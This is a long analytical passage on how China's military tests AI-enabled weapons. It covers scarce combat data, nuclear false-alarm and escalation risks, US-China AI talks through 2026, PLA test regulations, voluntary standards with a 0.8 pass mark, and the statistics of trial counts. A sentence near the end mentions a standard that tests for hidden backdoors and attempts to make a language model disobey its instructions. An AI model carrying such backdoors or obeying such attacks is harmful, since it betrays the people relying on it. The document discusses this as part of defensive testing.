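Even a careful buyer would find those error rates hard to measure. Suppose engineers manage 20 realistic trials under jamming, and the detector finds the target in 19 of them. The observed rate is 95%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%. The engineers could run 100,000 trials in a simulator and get an interval less than half a percentage point wide, but it would only describe the detector's performance in the simulator. It would probably still look like the better evidence in a briefing to a general, and an honest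 officer could recommend the system without knowing how often it will fail in a war.

The PLA can also restrict how it uses a system it doesn't fully trust. Suppose other intelligence narrows the search in the 1,000-object example to an area with 100 objects, including all 20 warships. Even with the detector's poor error rates in unfamiliar conditions, about 74% of the alarms would then be correct, up from 19%. A force could reasonably field a mediocre detector on the open sea and forbid its use in crowded waters. But commanders would have to keep to the restriction in a crisis, and the fighting that matters most to China would probably take place in some of the busiest waters in the world.

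The scarcity of combat data seems more likely to lead to systems being fielded with poorly known error rates than to long delays, at least for decision aids and sensors that support a human operator. The case for delay is stronger for a weapon that picks its own targets, because it can act on a false alarm and destroy a ferry before anyone checks.

### The American data advantage

The United States spent two decades fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, and presumably has far more combat data than China. It is still collecting more. An analyst told Military Times that AI was playing a key role in American and Israeli operations against Iran in 2026, identifying targets and helping to plan missions.

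People used to claim that China was rich in data. The technologist Kai-Fu Lee wrote that if data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia. Defense One's *Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI* (2023) replied that systems that need large amounts of data may prove unsuitable for defence, and that methods that need little could do better. CSET objected that a country's total data is a poor guide to any particular military use, where the advantage belongs to the country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training.

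The American advantage in combat data also shrinks when the data is judged by its relevance to a war over Taiwan. Most of the data from Afghanistan and Iraq would show people, vehicles and buildings on land, and the enemy there had no modern navy or air force and little ability to jam American sensors. That data should help a model find a truck in a town, but it should help much less with finding a Chinese destroyer behind decoys. China may even have more peacetime recordings of ships and aircraft around Taiwan than the United States does, since it can watch them from its own coast.

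The Pentagon also has trouble using the data it owns, and American complaints about this are very similar to the ones from Dalian. In May 2026 army researchers announced improvements that would let them use data from the army's main combat training centres "for the first time", according to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers unlock the power of performance data* (2026). In GovCIO Media & Research's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, other officials say the biggest obstacle to using AI in combat operations is giving it access to data in a suitably secure environment.

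Neither China nor the United States has data from a modern war between great powers, but the United States has many more people who have seen equipment fail under fire and know which simulator results to doubt. Their experience is probably a bigger advantage than the recordings, although it too will fade as veterans of Afghanistan and Iraq retire.

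## Escalation, crisis instability and the survival of nuclear forces

A ship detector's false alarms waste missiles and may sink ferries, but a false report of an incoming nuclear attack could do far more damage. Chinese strategists have been writing about AI's effect on such dangers since at least 2018. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026), a security scholar at the University of Sydney, reviews this literature and finds that Chinese analysts have relatively little trust in AI for nuclear command and want people to keep a central role there.

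This is probably the firmest caution in the Chinese writing on military AI. But much of the same literature expresses a fear that American AI will work too well. That fear gives the PLA no reason to test its own weapons more thoroughly and may encourage it to hurry.

Much of the writing that Yuan cites appeared in foreign-policy journals and think-tank reports. Some of it comes from military outlets, including Han Hongtao's 2022 article on AI in nuclear combat systems, in NUDT's journal, and a 2021 *PLA Daily* essay that called AI a key variable for global strategic stability. If most of those concerned about escalation are scholars outside the military, that would help explain why RAND found so little about it in PLA-linked publications from 2024 and 2025. It would also mean that most of the people with these concerns don't write requirements for missiles or run trials.

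### From a false alarm to a war

Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side thinks it would do better by striking first. Chinese analysts describe several ways AI could make a crisis less stable.

The simplest risk is a false alarm. An early-warning system has to distinguish missiles from other sources of heat flashes and radar tracks, and Yuan reports that Chinese analysts expect AI to make mistakes when its data is insufficient or biased. No country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so data on nuclear war is extremely scarce.

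A false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis, because leaders are then more inclined to believe it. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm is 1,000 times more likely when an attack is under way than when it isn't. On an ordinary day, leaders might put the chance of an attack at one in 100,000. The alarm raises this to only about 1%, so they would be right to look for a fault. In a crisis over Taiwan, they might already put the chance at one in 100, and the same alarm would raise it to about 91%. A warning system whose false alarms were all correctly dismissed in peacetime could therefore still be dangerous in a crisis.

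Faster decisions are a second danger. Yuan lists shorter decision times both among the advantages that the Chinese military expects from AI and among the risks that Chinese analysts see in nuclear command. A commander who decides faster than the enemy gains an advantage, but if both sides speed up, neither does, and both have less time to notice a mistake.

AI could also give leaders more time. If software analyzes a warning in one minute instead of ten, leaders can spend the other nine checking the warning. Chinese analysts seem to expect militaries to use the saved minutes to act sooner, which is plausible when each side believes the other is doing so.

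Trusting AI too much makes both dangers worse. One risk that Yuan draws from Chinese authors is that leaders who rely on AI analysis of compromised data may escalate unintentionally. Because the system is a black box, a leader can't easily find out why it reached a surprising conclusion. The same opacity means neither side can predict what the other's AI will recommend, or on what basis, so each has to guess how the other will react to a blockade or a missile test.

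Finally, Chinese authors warn about intrusions into command networks, in which an attacker could tamper with the data in a command system or poison the data used to train it. The attacker could be a third party that wants China and the United States to fight each other.

An intrusion can also escalate a crisis without changing any data. Suppose Chinese engineers find American code in a network that carries orders to nuclear missile units. The code may be there only to collect intelligence, but the engineers can't tell whether it could also block a launch order. Their leaders might conclude that an attack is coming.

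This last problem is an example of entanglement, where nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles or communications. Yuan, citing Han, lists three areas of concern: AI in nuclear command, AI-enhanced capabilities such as autonomy, and AI in non-nuclear systems that share platforms with nuclear command. An American strike on a shared command post, meant to stop conventional missiles, could look to Beijing like the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. An AI system that recommends targets would make such a strike more likely if it had no data on which command posts are shared, and China has strong reason to keep that secret.

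### How better sensing could expose a retaliatory force

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate. Some of its missiles sit in silos, which satellites can photograph. Others travel on trucks or in submarines and survive mainly because the enemy doesn't know where they are. Chinese analysts fear that AI will help the United States find these mobile missiles.

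Time helps a mobile launcher hide. If a satellite sees a launcher that can travel at speed *v*, then after time *t* the launcher could be anywhere within a circle of area

A = π(vt)²

A mobile launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres after an hour, but only about 314 square kilometres after ten minutes. If satellites pass over every ten minutes instead of every hour, the area to search therefore shrinks by a factor of 36. Roads and mountains make the real area smaller in both cases.

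Data fusion combines clues from different sensors. Suppose the search area has 1,000 places where a launcher could hide, and a radar image, an intercepted radio signal and the movement of supply trucks each rule out 90% of the wrong ones. Any one of these clues leaves about 100 wrong places, but all three together leave about one if their errors are independent. Human analysts could do this for a single launcher, but AI might do it for every launcher, all the time.

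Fusion can also miss targets, because each clue can wrongly rule out the correct location. If each of three clues does so independently 10% of the time, all three keep the correct location in only about 73% of cases. If an attacker can find 73 of a force's 100 launchers and destroys 90% of those it finds, about 34 launchers survive. If the attacker finds only ten, 91 survive.

Chinese authors raise two concerns that make this worse for China. Yuan, drawing on a 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, reports a fear that the United States could strike the launchers with precise conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. An American president might find a conventional attack much easier to order. Chinese authors also expect AI to improve American missile defences, which would face only the missiles that survived. If each of the 34 launchers fires one missile and the defences stop half,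 17 get through.

Seventeen nuclear warheads could still destroy 17 cities, and it's hard to imagine an American president accepting that. China kept a small nuclear force for decades on roughly this reasoning. The survivability argument is therefore mostly about whether Chinese planners can be confident that enough warheads would survive. They can't observe how well American software finds launchers, and its performance could change with the next update. Launchers of the same type also have the same shape and probably follow similar routines, so an American model that learns to recognize a routine may suddenly find nearly all of them.

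Lower confidence raises the pressure to act early. Suppose leaders believe with probability *q* that an attack is under way. Let *W* be the extra harm from launching if no attack was coming, and *D* the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Launching early looks better only if

q > W / (W + D)

If most of the force would survive an attack, waiting does little harm and *D* is small. With *W* at 99 times *D*, leaders would need to be more than 99% sure of an attack before launching. If an attack could destroy most of the force, *D* is larger, and with *W* at nine times *D* the threshold falls to 90%. The crisis alarm in the earlier example left leaders 91% sure, which is enough for them to launch a vulnerable force but not a secure one. About one in eleven of those launches would be a response to a false alarm.

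Real leaders don't decide like this. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first also weighs against launching on any warning, although the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* describes launch on warning as compatible with that promise. But the example shows how exposed launchers and false alarms, which Chinese authors usually describe separately, become more dangerous together.

The Chinese analysts in Yuan's review are generally confident that strategic stability can survive. They point out that current uses of AI are tentative and limited, and that nuclear powers work hard to protect their forces by hardening them, hiding them and building spares. To some extent they also agree that no nuclear power clearly intends to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. They expect AI to matter more in the systems around the weapons, such as early warning and missile defence.

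### Fear of American AI and doubt about Chinese AI

An article about AI and nuclear risk may sound cautious because its author fears that American AI will find Chinese launchers, or because its author doubts that AI can be trusted in a Chinese command post. These concerns have different implications for how China will test its weapons, since the natural remedies for the first are more missiles, better hiding places and better Chinese AI, while those for the second are more human control and more trials.

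Yuan's review contains many examples of Chinese writers fearing American AI and doubting AI in general. The fears are about specific American capabilities, including intelligence systems, targeting, missile defence and protection against jamming. Yuan found little public information about AI in China's own nuclear command, and no detailed discussion of Chinese work on it. Chinese writers can express general doubts about AI without criticizing any Chinese system. This fits Bresnick's point about self-censorship, but readers cannot tell whether the doubts apply to anything China has built.

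A technical weakness that worries one Chinese author can reassure another. Engineers worry that an enemy can easily deceive an image-recognition network. But Chinese launcher crews could exploit the same weakness. Yuan describes warnings that adversaries may disguise mobile launchers or alter their design to mislead sensors. If American AI is as fragile as Chinese engineers believe neural networks to be, China's launchers are safer than its strategists fear.

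China could respond to better American tracking by relying more on silos and launch on warning. It already appears to be moving in that direction, though outsiders cannot tell how much American AI has contributed. The United States already knows where the silos are, so better tracking would not help it find them. But launch on warning depends on accurate warning, so fear of American AI would lead China to depend more heavily on its own sensors and software, giving the PLA a stronger reason to make sure they work.

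Better sensing could threaten China, but China is also pursuing it. Yuan quotes a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who write that Beijing has deployed sensors in the oceans and in space and hopes eventually to track American submarines around the world. Chinese authors argue that major powers will pursue such capabilities even if they don't intend to strike first, because neither side trusts the other's intentions, and China's own programme seems to be an example.

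In 2021 the Chinese foreign ministry issued a position paper on military AI. According to Yuan, Beijing's proposals include agreements that would prohibit countries from using AI-enabled weapons to attack each other's strategic assets. Such agreements would address the fear that American AI could expose China's deterrent, but not the risk of a Chinese weapon failing in other kinds of battle.

### What the two governments have agreed

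China and the United States have little practice talking about nuclear risk. Washington and Moscow began serious exchanges after the Cuban missile crisis, but Yuan finds no comparable turning point between Washington and Beijing. The Chinese and US militaries developed a few confidence-building measures between 1998 and 2015. Discussion of nuclear weapons took place mostly among scholars and former officials, in Track II dialogues.

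Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House wanted to limit AI's role in nuclear command. Hopes for a joint statement had been high before the meeting, but the two governments took another year to reach an agreement on nuclear command.

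China and the United States held their first official AI talks in May 2024. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, suggested then that they prioritize human control over decisions, since both had already supported international principles on this. The two governments also set up a working group on nuclear command that year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*.

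Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that this commitment took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are habitually sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so Beijing had to differ openly from Moscow. Beijing's agreement despite these obstacles makes the promise somewhat more informative than its seemingly uncontroversial content suggests.

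The Lima promise of human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out the warnings and analysis that leaders would base that decision on, which is where Chinese authors see most of the danger. France, Britain and the United States have endorsed a broader principle that includes every action critical to "informing and executing" the decision. China would still be keeping the Lima promise if a Chinese leader personally ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack.

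Little followed at first. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the leaders didn't discuss it in depth and no talks resulted, according to CNAS (2026). Before the next summit, in Beijing in May 2026, CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm the nuclear commitment and send experts to work out the details. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) called for the leaders to also discuss how to handle AI errors in a crisis.

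The Beijing summit produced a new phrase, a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. Nuclear strategists use "strategic stability" to describe forces that give nobody a reason to strike first, but the two governments use it much more loosely. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the meeting had put AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

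US-China talks on AI resumed in September 2026, at a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November" and kept to "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

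Saalman and Su explain in *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that diplomats dominated the Biden–Xi summits, but trade officials and company executives were much more prominent in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice on the talks. This may suit discussions of commercial models, but treasury and commerce officials are poorly placed to settle how a missile force may use AI.

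The incident channel would be useful in the kind of crisis that Chinese authors describe if it covered weapons, but it isn't clear that it does. Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement explaining who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If a software fault caused a Chinese drone to stray towards an American ship, Beijing might or might not regard that as an AI incident.

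The recipient would also have to believe a message sent through the channel. An American admiral who hears that an approaching swarm is malfunctioning has to consider that the message may be a trick to delay a response. The United States currently knows very little about how China tests its drones or what they do when they lose contact, and knowing more would make the message more credible to the admiral.

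In a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The word "release" suggests commercial models, and the reported remarks do not extend the exchange to weapons.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, as reported by Lawder and Chiacu, they agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, which goes well beyond nuclear weapons. Xinhua's readout, which the PLA's news site carried, is much vaguer. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI risks, and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The readout mentions neither military decisions nor nuclear weapons, although it refers repeatedly to strategic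 stability.

| Wording | What people must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warnings and analysis behind the decision, and all conventional weapons |
| France, Britain and the United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Conventional weapons |
| Bessent on the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | The start of any major military operation | What counts as major, and what weapons may do once the operation has begun |
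| Xinhua on the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | AI in general | Whether and how this applies to the military |

Summit readouts often differ, and Beijing may have agreed to more than Xinhua printed. But until a Chinese source confirms the military commitment, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a private conversation. Contrary to the usual American picture, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control.

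It is unclear whether the technical session due in November took place separately or whether the governments counted the Shenzhen meeting as that session. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Does nuclear caution carry over to conventional weapons?

The Lima statement suggests that caution about AI in nuclear weapons carries over only weakly to other military uses. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but on military AI in general they stressed the need to consider the risks and develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner", which commits neither country to anything specific.

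Automating a nuclear launch would gain China very little, because a retaliatory strike is still useful if a person takes a few minutes to order it. A mistaken launch could also do almost unlimited harm. A drone that has to shoot down another drone may have only seconds, and if it makes a mistake the PLA may lose nothing more than the drone. A military that weighs risks and benefits carefully could therefore be very strict about automating nuclear launches and quite lax about automating drone combat, without being inconsistent.

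Yuan writes that analysts expect AI to affect conventional weapons more than nuclear ones, and that the caution about nuclear weapons comes mainly from ethical concerns and fear of losing control. The Chinese literature mostly follows this pattern. China has declined to sign declarations on military AI from international summits, and some analysts think it wants to keep as much flexibility as possible.

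Not all Chinese experts want to keep AI out of nuclear command. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, the Tsinghua scholar Sun calls a complete ban unrealistic. He proposes that China and the U.S. agree on red lines instead, and wants them to consider the possible benefits as well. Another Chinese expert, whose proposals appear in AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue*, wanted the talks between the two countries to cover red lines in nuclear command and loss of control in autonomous systems.

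Entanglement is the best argument that some caution should carry over to conventional weapons. If a conventional weapon can start a nuclear war by hitting the wrong command post or satellite, a government that fears nuclear escalation has to care about how that weapon behaves. Yuan notes that Chinese thinking about a war over Taiwan includes the benefits and risks of striking American satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A Chinese planner who takes those risks seriously would want a person to approve each such strike and good evidence that the weapon will hit the intended satellite.

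This reason for caution applies to a fairly small set of weapons, including anti-satellite systems, long-range missiles and systems operating near American nuclear submarines. It applies much less to a cheap attack drone over a beach in Taiwan. Even for the sensitive weapons, Chinese leaders could limit the danger by restricting targets and keeping launch authority at the top, which they may find easier than improving the trials. Nuclear caution is therefore better evidence of who in China will be allowed to order an attack than of how thoroughly the PLA will have tested the weapon.

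## How China tests intelligent equipment

The most direct evidence of how thoroughly the PLA tests its weapons comes from its testing rules and what its testers write about them. The rules are binding and apply to military equipment in general. But years after the main regulations took effect, Chinese testers still complain that they lack the standards, test ranges and methods to judge weapons that use AI.

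### The regulations of 2022

In February 2022 Xi signed an order issuing new regulations on the test and appraisal of military equipment. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022) describes them as the fundamental rule for this work. They have 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on 10 February.

Grevatt, in *China introduces equipment testing guidelines*, lists the stages that the regulations cover, though not in chronological order. The usual Chinese sequence is as follows:

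1. In performance trials (性能试验), testers check the equipment against its technical specifications, for example whether a drone's camera can find a vehicle at the required distance.
2. A status appraisal (状态鉴定) settles whether the design is good enough to go further.
3. Combat trials (作战试验) put the equipment into conditions close to a real battle, with an opponent. Wang Zhi (2019), a researcher at a PLA unit in Beijing, explains that they measure how effective and suitable the equipment is for its missions.
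4. The PLA approves the design for fielding (列装定型). This is probably what Grevatt's list calls an "installation assessment".
5. In-service assessment (在役考核) continues after units have received the equipment.

China clearly has a procedure, although NSCAI had written a year earlier that China's procedures were secret, if they existed at all. How strict the procedure is remains secret, since the published summaries contain no pass marks or minimum number of trials. According to Grevatt, the regulations are also meant to reflect the PLA's interest in intelligentization, but that aim doesn't specify how to test a neural network.

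The regulations may have given the PLA more power over its suppliers. In *China’s military ‘gets final say on weapons’ with new combat-readiness rules*, Chan reports that Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, said their main purpose was to let the PLA make the final decision because it is the consumer. This removes one conflict of interest, since a manufacturer wants its own product to pass, but it helps less if the PLA itself is in a hurry.

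Xi has since signed interim rules on supervising equipment procurement contracts, which took effect on 20 March 2022, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment procurement contracts* (2022). Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) reports that the revised regulations cover quality control and acceptance, and aim for high quality, efficiency and low costs. These aims can conflict, because more live trials would improve quality but take longer and cost more.

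Official military standards, which carry the prefix GJB, rank below the regulations. The 1984 rules on military standardization define them as the common technical basis for defence research, production, use and maintenance. One standard, GJB 3677B-2023, sets out how the PLA's military representatives should inspect equipment that the PLA buys or has repaired. Such inspection mainly catches items that differ from the approved product. If a missile's approved software mistakes decoys for ships, every missile with that software could pass inspection.

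### What the testers say they lack

The writers Bresnick surveyed generally agreed that testing is essential for trust in intelligent systems. Bresnick notes that, because the subject was fairly new, they wrote more about how to build a testing regime than about the faults of the existing one. Some of the faults they described are specific to China. One article said developers were building combat systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", and others said China was developing unmanned boats and underwater vehicles without robust standards.

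Without a common standard, each manufacturer can choose the trials that suit its drone. Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou, who study missile seekers, therefore want standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles. If one company reports 95% accuracy on its own pictures and another reports 90% on different ones, nobody knows which seeker is better until both have classified the same pictures. The testers would have to keep those pictures from the companies, which could otherwise train their models on them, and add new ones whenever an adversary changes its decoys.

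Xue Ying and Fang Chao raise the problem of measuring a system's intelligence, and argue that people will distrust a system whose intelligence nobody can verify. A single measure probably would not help much. A drone may plan excellent routes but fail to distinguish an ambulance from an army truck, and a commander would learn little about either ability from an average of the two. Separate failure rates for each task would be more useful, though they require more trials.

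Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang add that the tests can be dangerous. An autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target on a range may attack the people testing it. Testers can remove the warhead or restrict where the weapon may fly, but then the test is less like a battle.

These articles date from before or just after the 2022 regulations, and similar complaints have continued. Tang (2024), of PLA Unit 32200, writes in *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal* that current work can't meet the needs of testing under the new system. Tang is writing about how well equipment withstands its environment, not specifically about AI. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), who work in Jiuquan in China's north-western desert, address AI more directly in *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System*. They call for research on test standards and theory, better training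 for testers and an "intelligent shooting range".

Li and colleagues are interested in groups of intelligent equipment that work together, which may behave in ways that no single piece does alone. Two drones that each avoid obstacles perfectly might repeatedly dodge into each other's path. Some authors in Bresnick's survey likewise want suppliers to test every component rigorously, then the whole drone, and then the swarm.

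The PLA also has trouble using data from trials it has already run. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes one type of aviation equipment whose many trials had produced a huge amount of data. Others could make little use of it because its codes were inconsistent and nobody had defined what to share or how to connect the computers. Ye and colleagues wrote standards for that one type and built a platform to share the data. This is a modest achievement, but unlike most of the literature, the paper reports completed work.

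### Frameworks and parallel battlefields

*Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry* (Xu, 2020), an early proposal from CETC's standardization centre, maps out which standards intelligent weapons need and in what areas China should develop them. Xu wants standards partly to make development more orderly and partly to capture the technological high ground. Xu also expects intelligent weapons to become "war subjects" that no longer need people to control them directly. Support for standards therefore isn't necessarily a sign of caution, and a good standard could even speed up fielding by specifying what manufacturers have to prove.

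Gu, Li and Wang (2024), of PLA Unit 91404 in Qinhuangdao, propose a framework for trials in *Reflections on the Test Evaluation of Military Intelligent Equipment*. It has three main parts: testing against specifications, assessing abilities and evaluating the equipment's state. They also want a common platform for measuring levels of intelligence, and a fast, closed loop for verifying intelligent functions.

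The framework includes "incremental assessment", which seems to mean measuring what the intelligent functions add. Suppose a patrol boat finds 70 of 100 targets with its ordinary software and 85 with AI, an increment of 15. Testers should also compare the errors, because the AI may have found 20 new targets but missed five that the ordinary software found. The overall improvement can hide this new weakness, which an enemy could exploit.

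Gu and colleagues still describe a framework to build. So do Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields*, who consider traditional testing inadequate for intelligent unmanned systems. They would link a physical battlefield, a virtual one and a "cognitive" one, and keep testing throughout a system's life. Roughly, it would work like this:

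- Engineers build a virtual copy of the physical battlefield.
- Red and blue forces fight in the virtual copy, and engineers use the results to improve the model.
- The improved model goes back into physical equipment, whose performance shows where the virtual battlefield was wrong.
- Evaluators score the system, estimate how much confidence the results deserve, and begin again.

Continuous testing makes sense for software that changes after a weapon enters service. A retrained model may handle fog better and jamming worse, so last year's good result doesn't fully apply. But continuous testing could also be used as an excuse to field a weapon early and finish testing it later. Much depends on whether anyone can take the weapon out of service when a later test goes badly, and Liu and colleagues' proposal to integrate testing with warfare doesn't resolve this.

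Cost is one reason to move trials onto computers. Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, built a digital platform for the combat trial of one piece of equipment and found it quicker and cheaper than a live trial. They propose a cycle of modelling, testing and verification to make such models more credible. Checking the models is essential for the same reasons as when AI is trained in simulators.

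A team at China's Academy of Military Sciences has also tested eight large language models on 1,557 questions about defence science and technology (Morris and Gao 2025, *PLA Watch #2*). The models' knowledge of the field was strong, but they had significant gaps when researching current developments or particular themes. The team still recommended adopting the technology more actively.

### A pass mark of 0.8

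*Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* is much more concrete. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, published it as standard T/CICC 02007 on 29 September 2025. The standard contains formulas for scoring groups of unmanned systems on how well they perceive a situation, make decisions, plan their routes and control their movements.

Many of the scores are simple ratios. The detection rate is the number of targets found divided by the number present:

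P = N(found) / N(present)

A group that finds 45 of 50 targets scores 0.9. The threat assessment score is the share of the system's threat judgments that are correct. The drafters say industry standards usually set a minimum for this score, such as 0.8, before a system may enter real combat. This is a rare public example of a Chinese pass mark for military AI, although the drafters present it as common practice rather than their own requirement.

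A system that barely passes would misjudge one threat in five. That may be tolerable if an operator checks each judgment, but it would be alarming in a drone that attacks autonomously in a busy strait.

The standard also doesn't specify how many judgments to test. Eight correct judgments out of ten and 800 out of 1,000 both score 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 44% to 97% with ten judgments and about 77% to 82% with 1,000. A manufacturer that tests only ten could therefore pass with a system that is right less than half the time.

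The standard combines the scores using both expert judgment and entropy weighting, a method that gives more weight to measures on which the tested systems differ. This is useful for choosing between products, but it can hide a fault they all share. If every drone in the comparison recognizes only 40% of decoys, entropy weighting alone would give decoy recognition a weight of zero. The standard partly solves this by having experts rank the measures and giving each measure at least as much weight as any ranked below it in the same group. However, if the experts rank decoy recognition last, the shared fault still won't affect the total score.

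Totals above 0.75 earn the top grade, "swarm intelligence". Suppose threat assessment carries a tenth of the weight and a group scores zero on it but 0.9 on everything else. Its total is 0.81, so it gets the top grade without judging any threat correctly. A minimum score for each vital task would prevent this, and the 0.8 threshold could serve as that minimum if a buyer insisted on it.

A companion standard, T/CICC 02008, describes the tests. Engineers begin with a digital simulation, then connect real hardware to a simulator, and finally test real vehicles outdoors. Each stage must pass a review before the next begins. The tests must cover at least clear daylight, rain at dusk and fog at night, as well as communication delays of up to two seconds, loss of satellite navigation and the failure of some vehicles. Outdoor tests can include jamming, wind from portable fans and a covered GPS antenna.

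These are sensible tests, but T/CICC 02008 doesn't specify a number of runs either. Its temperature and vibration limits come from a standard for small civilian drones and are probably too mild for many weapons. The drafters included China's flight test institute, the drone maker Zhuhai Ziyan and an agricultural company from Qiandao Lake. The standard seems to be meant for a broad range of users, not specifically the PLA.

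The Chinese Institute of Command and Control's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* appeared in November 2025. Contributors came from organizations including Beihang University and the state shipbuilding, ordnance and electronics groups. The standard grades testability, meaning how thoroughly people can test a system, from A to E. Its methods include adversarial samples, searches for hidden backdoors, and attempts to make a language model disobey its instructions. Chinese specialists had warned about several of these dangers for years, and at least some of them now have written test methods.

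One measure is the share of planned attacks that the testers carried out. A team that plans two easy attacks and carries out both scores 100%, while one that plans 50 and carries out 40 scores 80%. The score means little unless someone independent of the manufacturer writes the list of planned attacks.

The documents differ greatly in authority:

| Document | Year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations on test and appraisal | 2022 | Binding CMC regulations |
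| Interim rules on procurement contracts | 2022 | Binding CMC rules |
| GJB 3677B on inspection and acceptance | 2023 | Official military standard |
| Revised regulations on equipment research | 2025 | Binding CMC regulations |
| T/CICC 02007, 02008 and 35019 (testability) | 2025 | Voluntary standards of a learned society |
| Xu's standards framework | 2020 | Research proposal |
| Gu and colleagues' test framework | 2024 | Proposal by members of a PLA unit |
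| Liu and colleagues' life-cycle testing | 2025 | Research proposal |

In the public documents, the detailed methods for AI appear only in voluntary standards, while the binding rules are general. The PLA could make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract, or could copy its methods into a GJB standard. It may also have classified AI standards that are stricter than the public ones.

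### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a single failure |
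|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

About 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. If the weapon fails once, testers need about 473 trials to support the 1% claim. Twenty trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 14%.

A military can test a cheap drone 300 times, but it is unlikely to fire 300 long-range missiles in tests, because that would use up a large part of many arsenals. Engineers can instead fly the missile's seeker on an aircraft, which allows many more trials, though the aircraft flies more slowly than the missile and along a different path.

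The result also holds only for the conditions tested. If testers divide 300 trials without a failure equally among the three combinations of weather and light in T/CICC 02008, they have 100 in each, which is only enough to support a failure rate below about 3% in fog at night. To support a rate below 1% in every combination of five kinds of weather, four kinds of jamming and five types of target, they would need 299 trials without a failure in each of the 100 combinations, or 29,900 altogether.

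Untested conditions can easily cause most of a weapon's failures. If a weapon fails 1% of the time in familiar conditions and 50% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and a tenth of its wartime missions take place in unfamiliar conditions, it will fail 5.9% of the time overall. Testers could not discover this by running more trials in familiar conditions.

Repeated trials of software may also not be independent, because it may make the same mistake every time it meets the same decoy. Suppose testers run 300 trials with only ten decoy designs, 30 times each, and the seeker is never fooled. They have learned a lot about those ten designs, but even if the ten are a random sample of those an enemy might use, the testers can't rule out that the seeker would fall for about a quarter of the rest. Testing 300 designs once each would be better.

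If engineers retrain a model every month and want new evidence for the 1% claim each time, they need to run about ten trials a day, all without a failure. They would probably repeat a smaller set of trials and argue that the old evidence still applies. That argument is reasonable after a minor change, but hard to justify when nobody can predict how a neural network will behave after retraining.

These sums are the same for every military, and they make the Chinese complaints about the cost of trials easy to understand.

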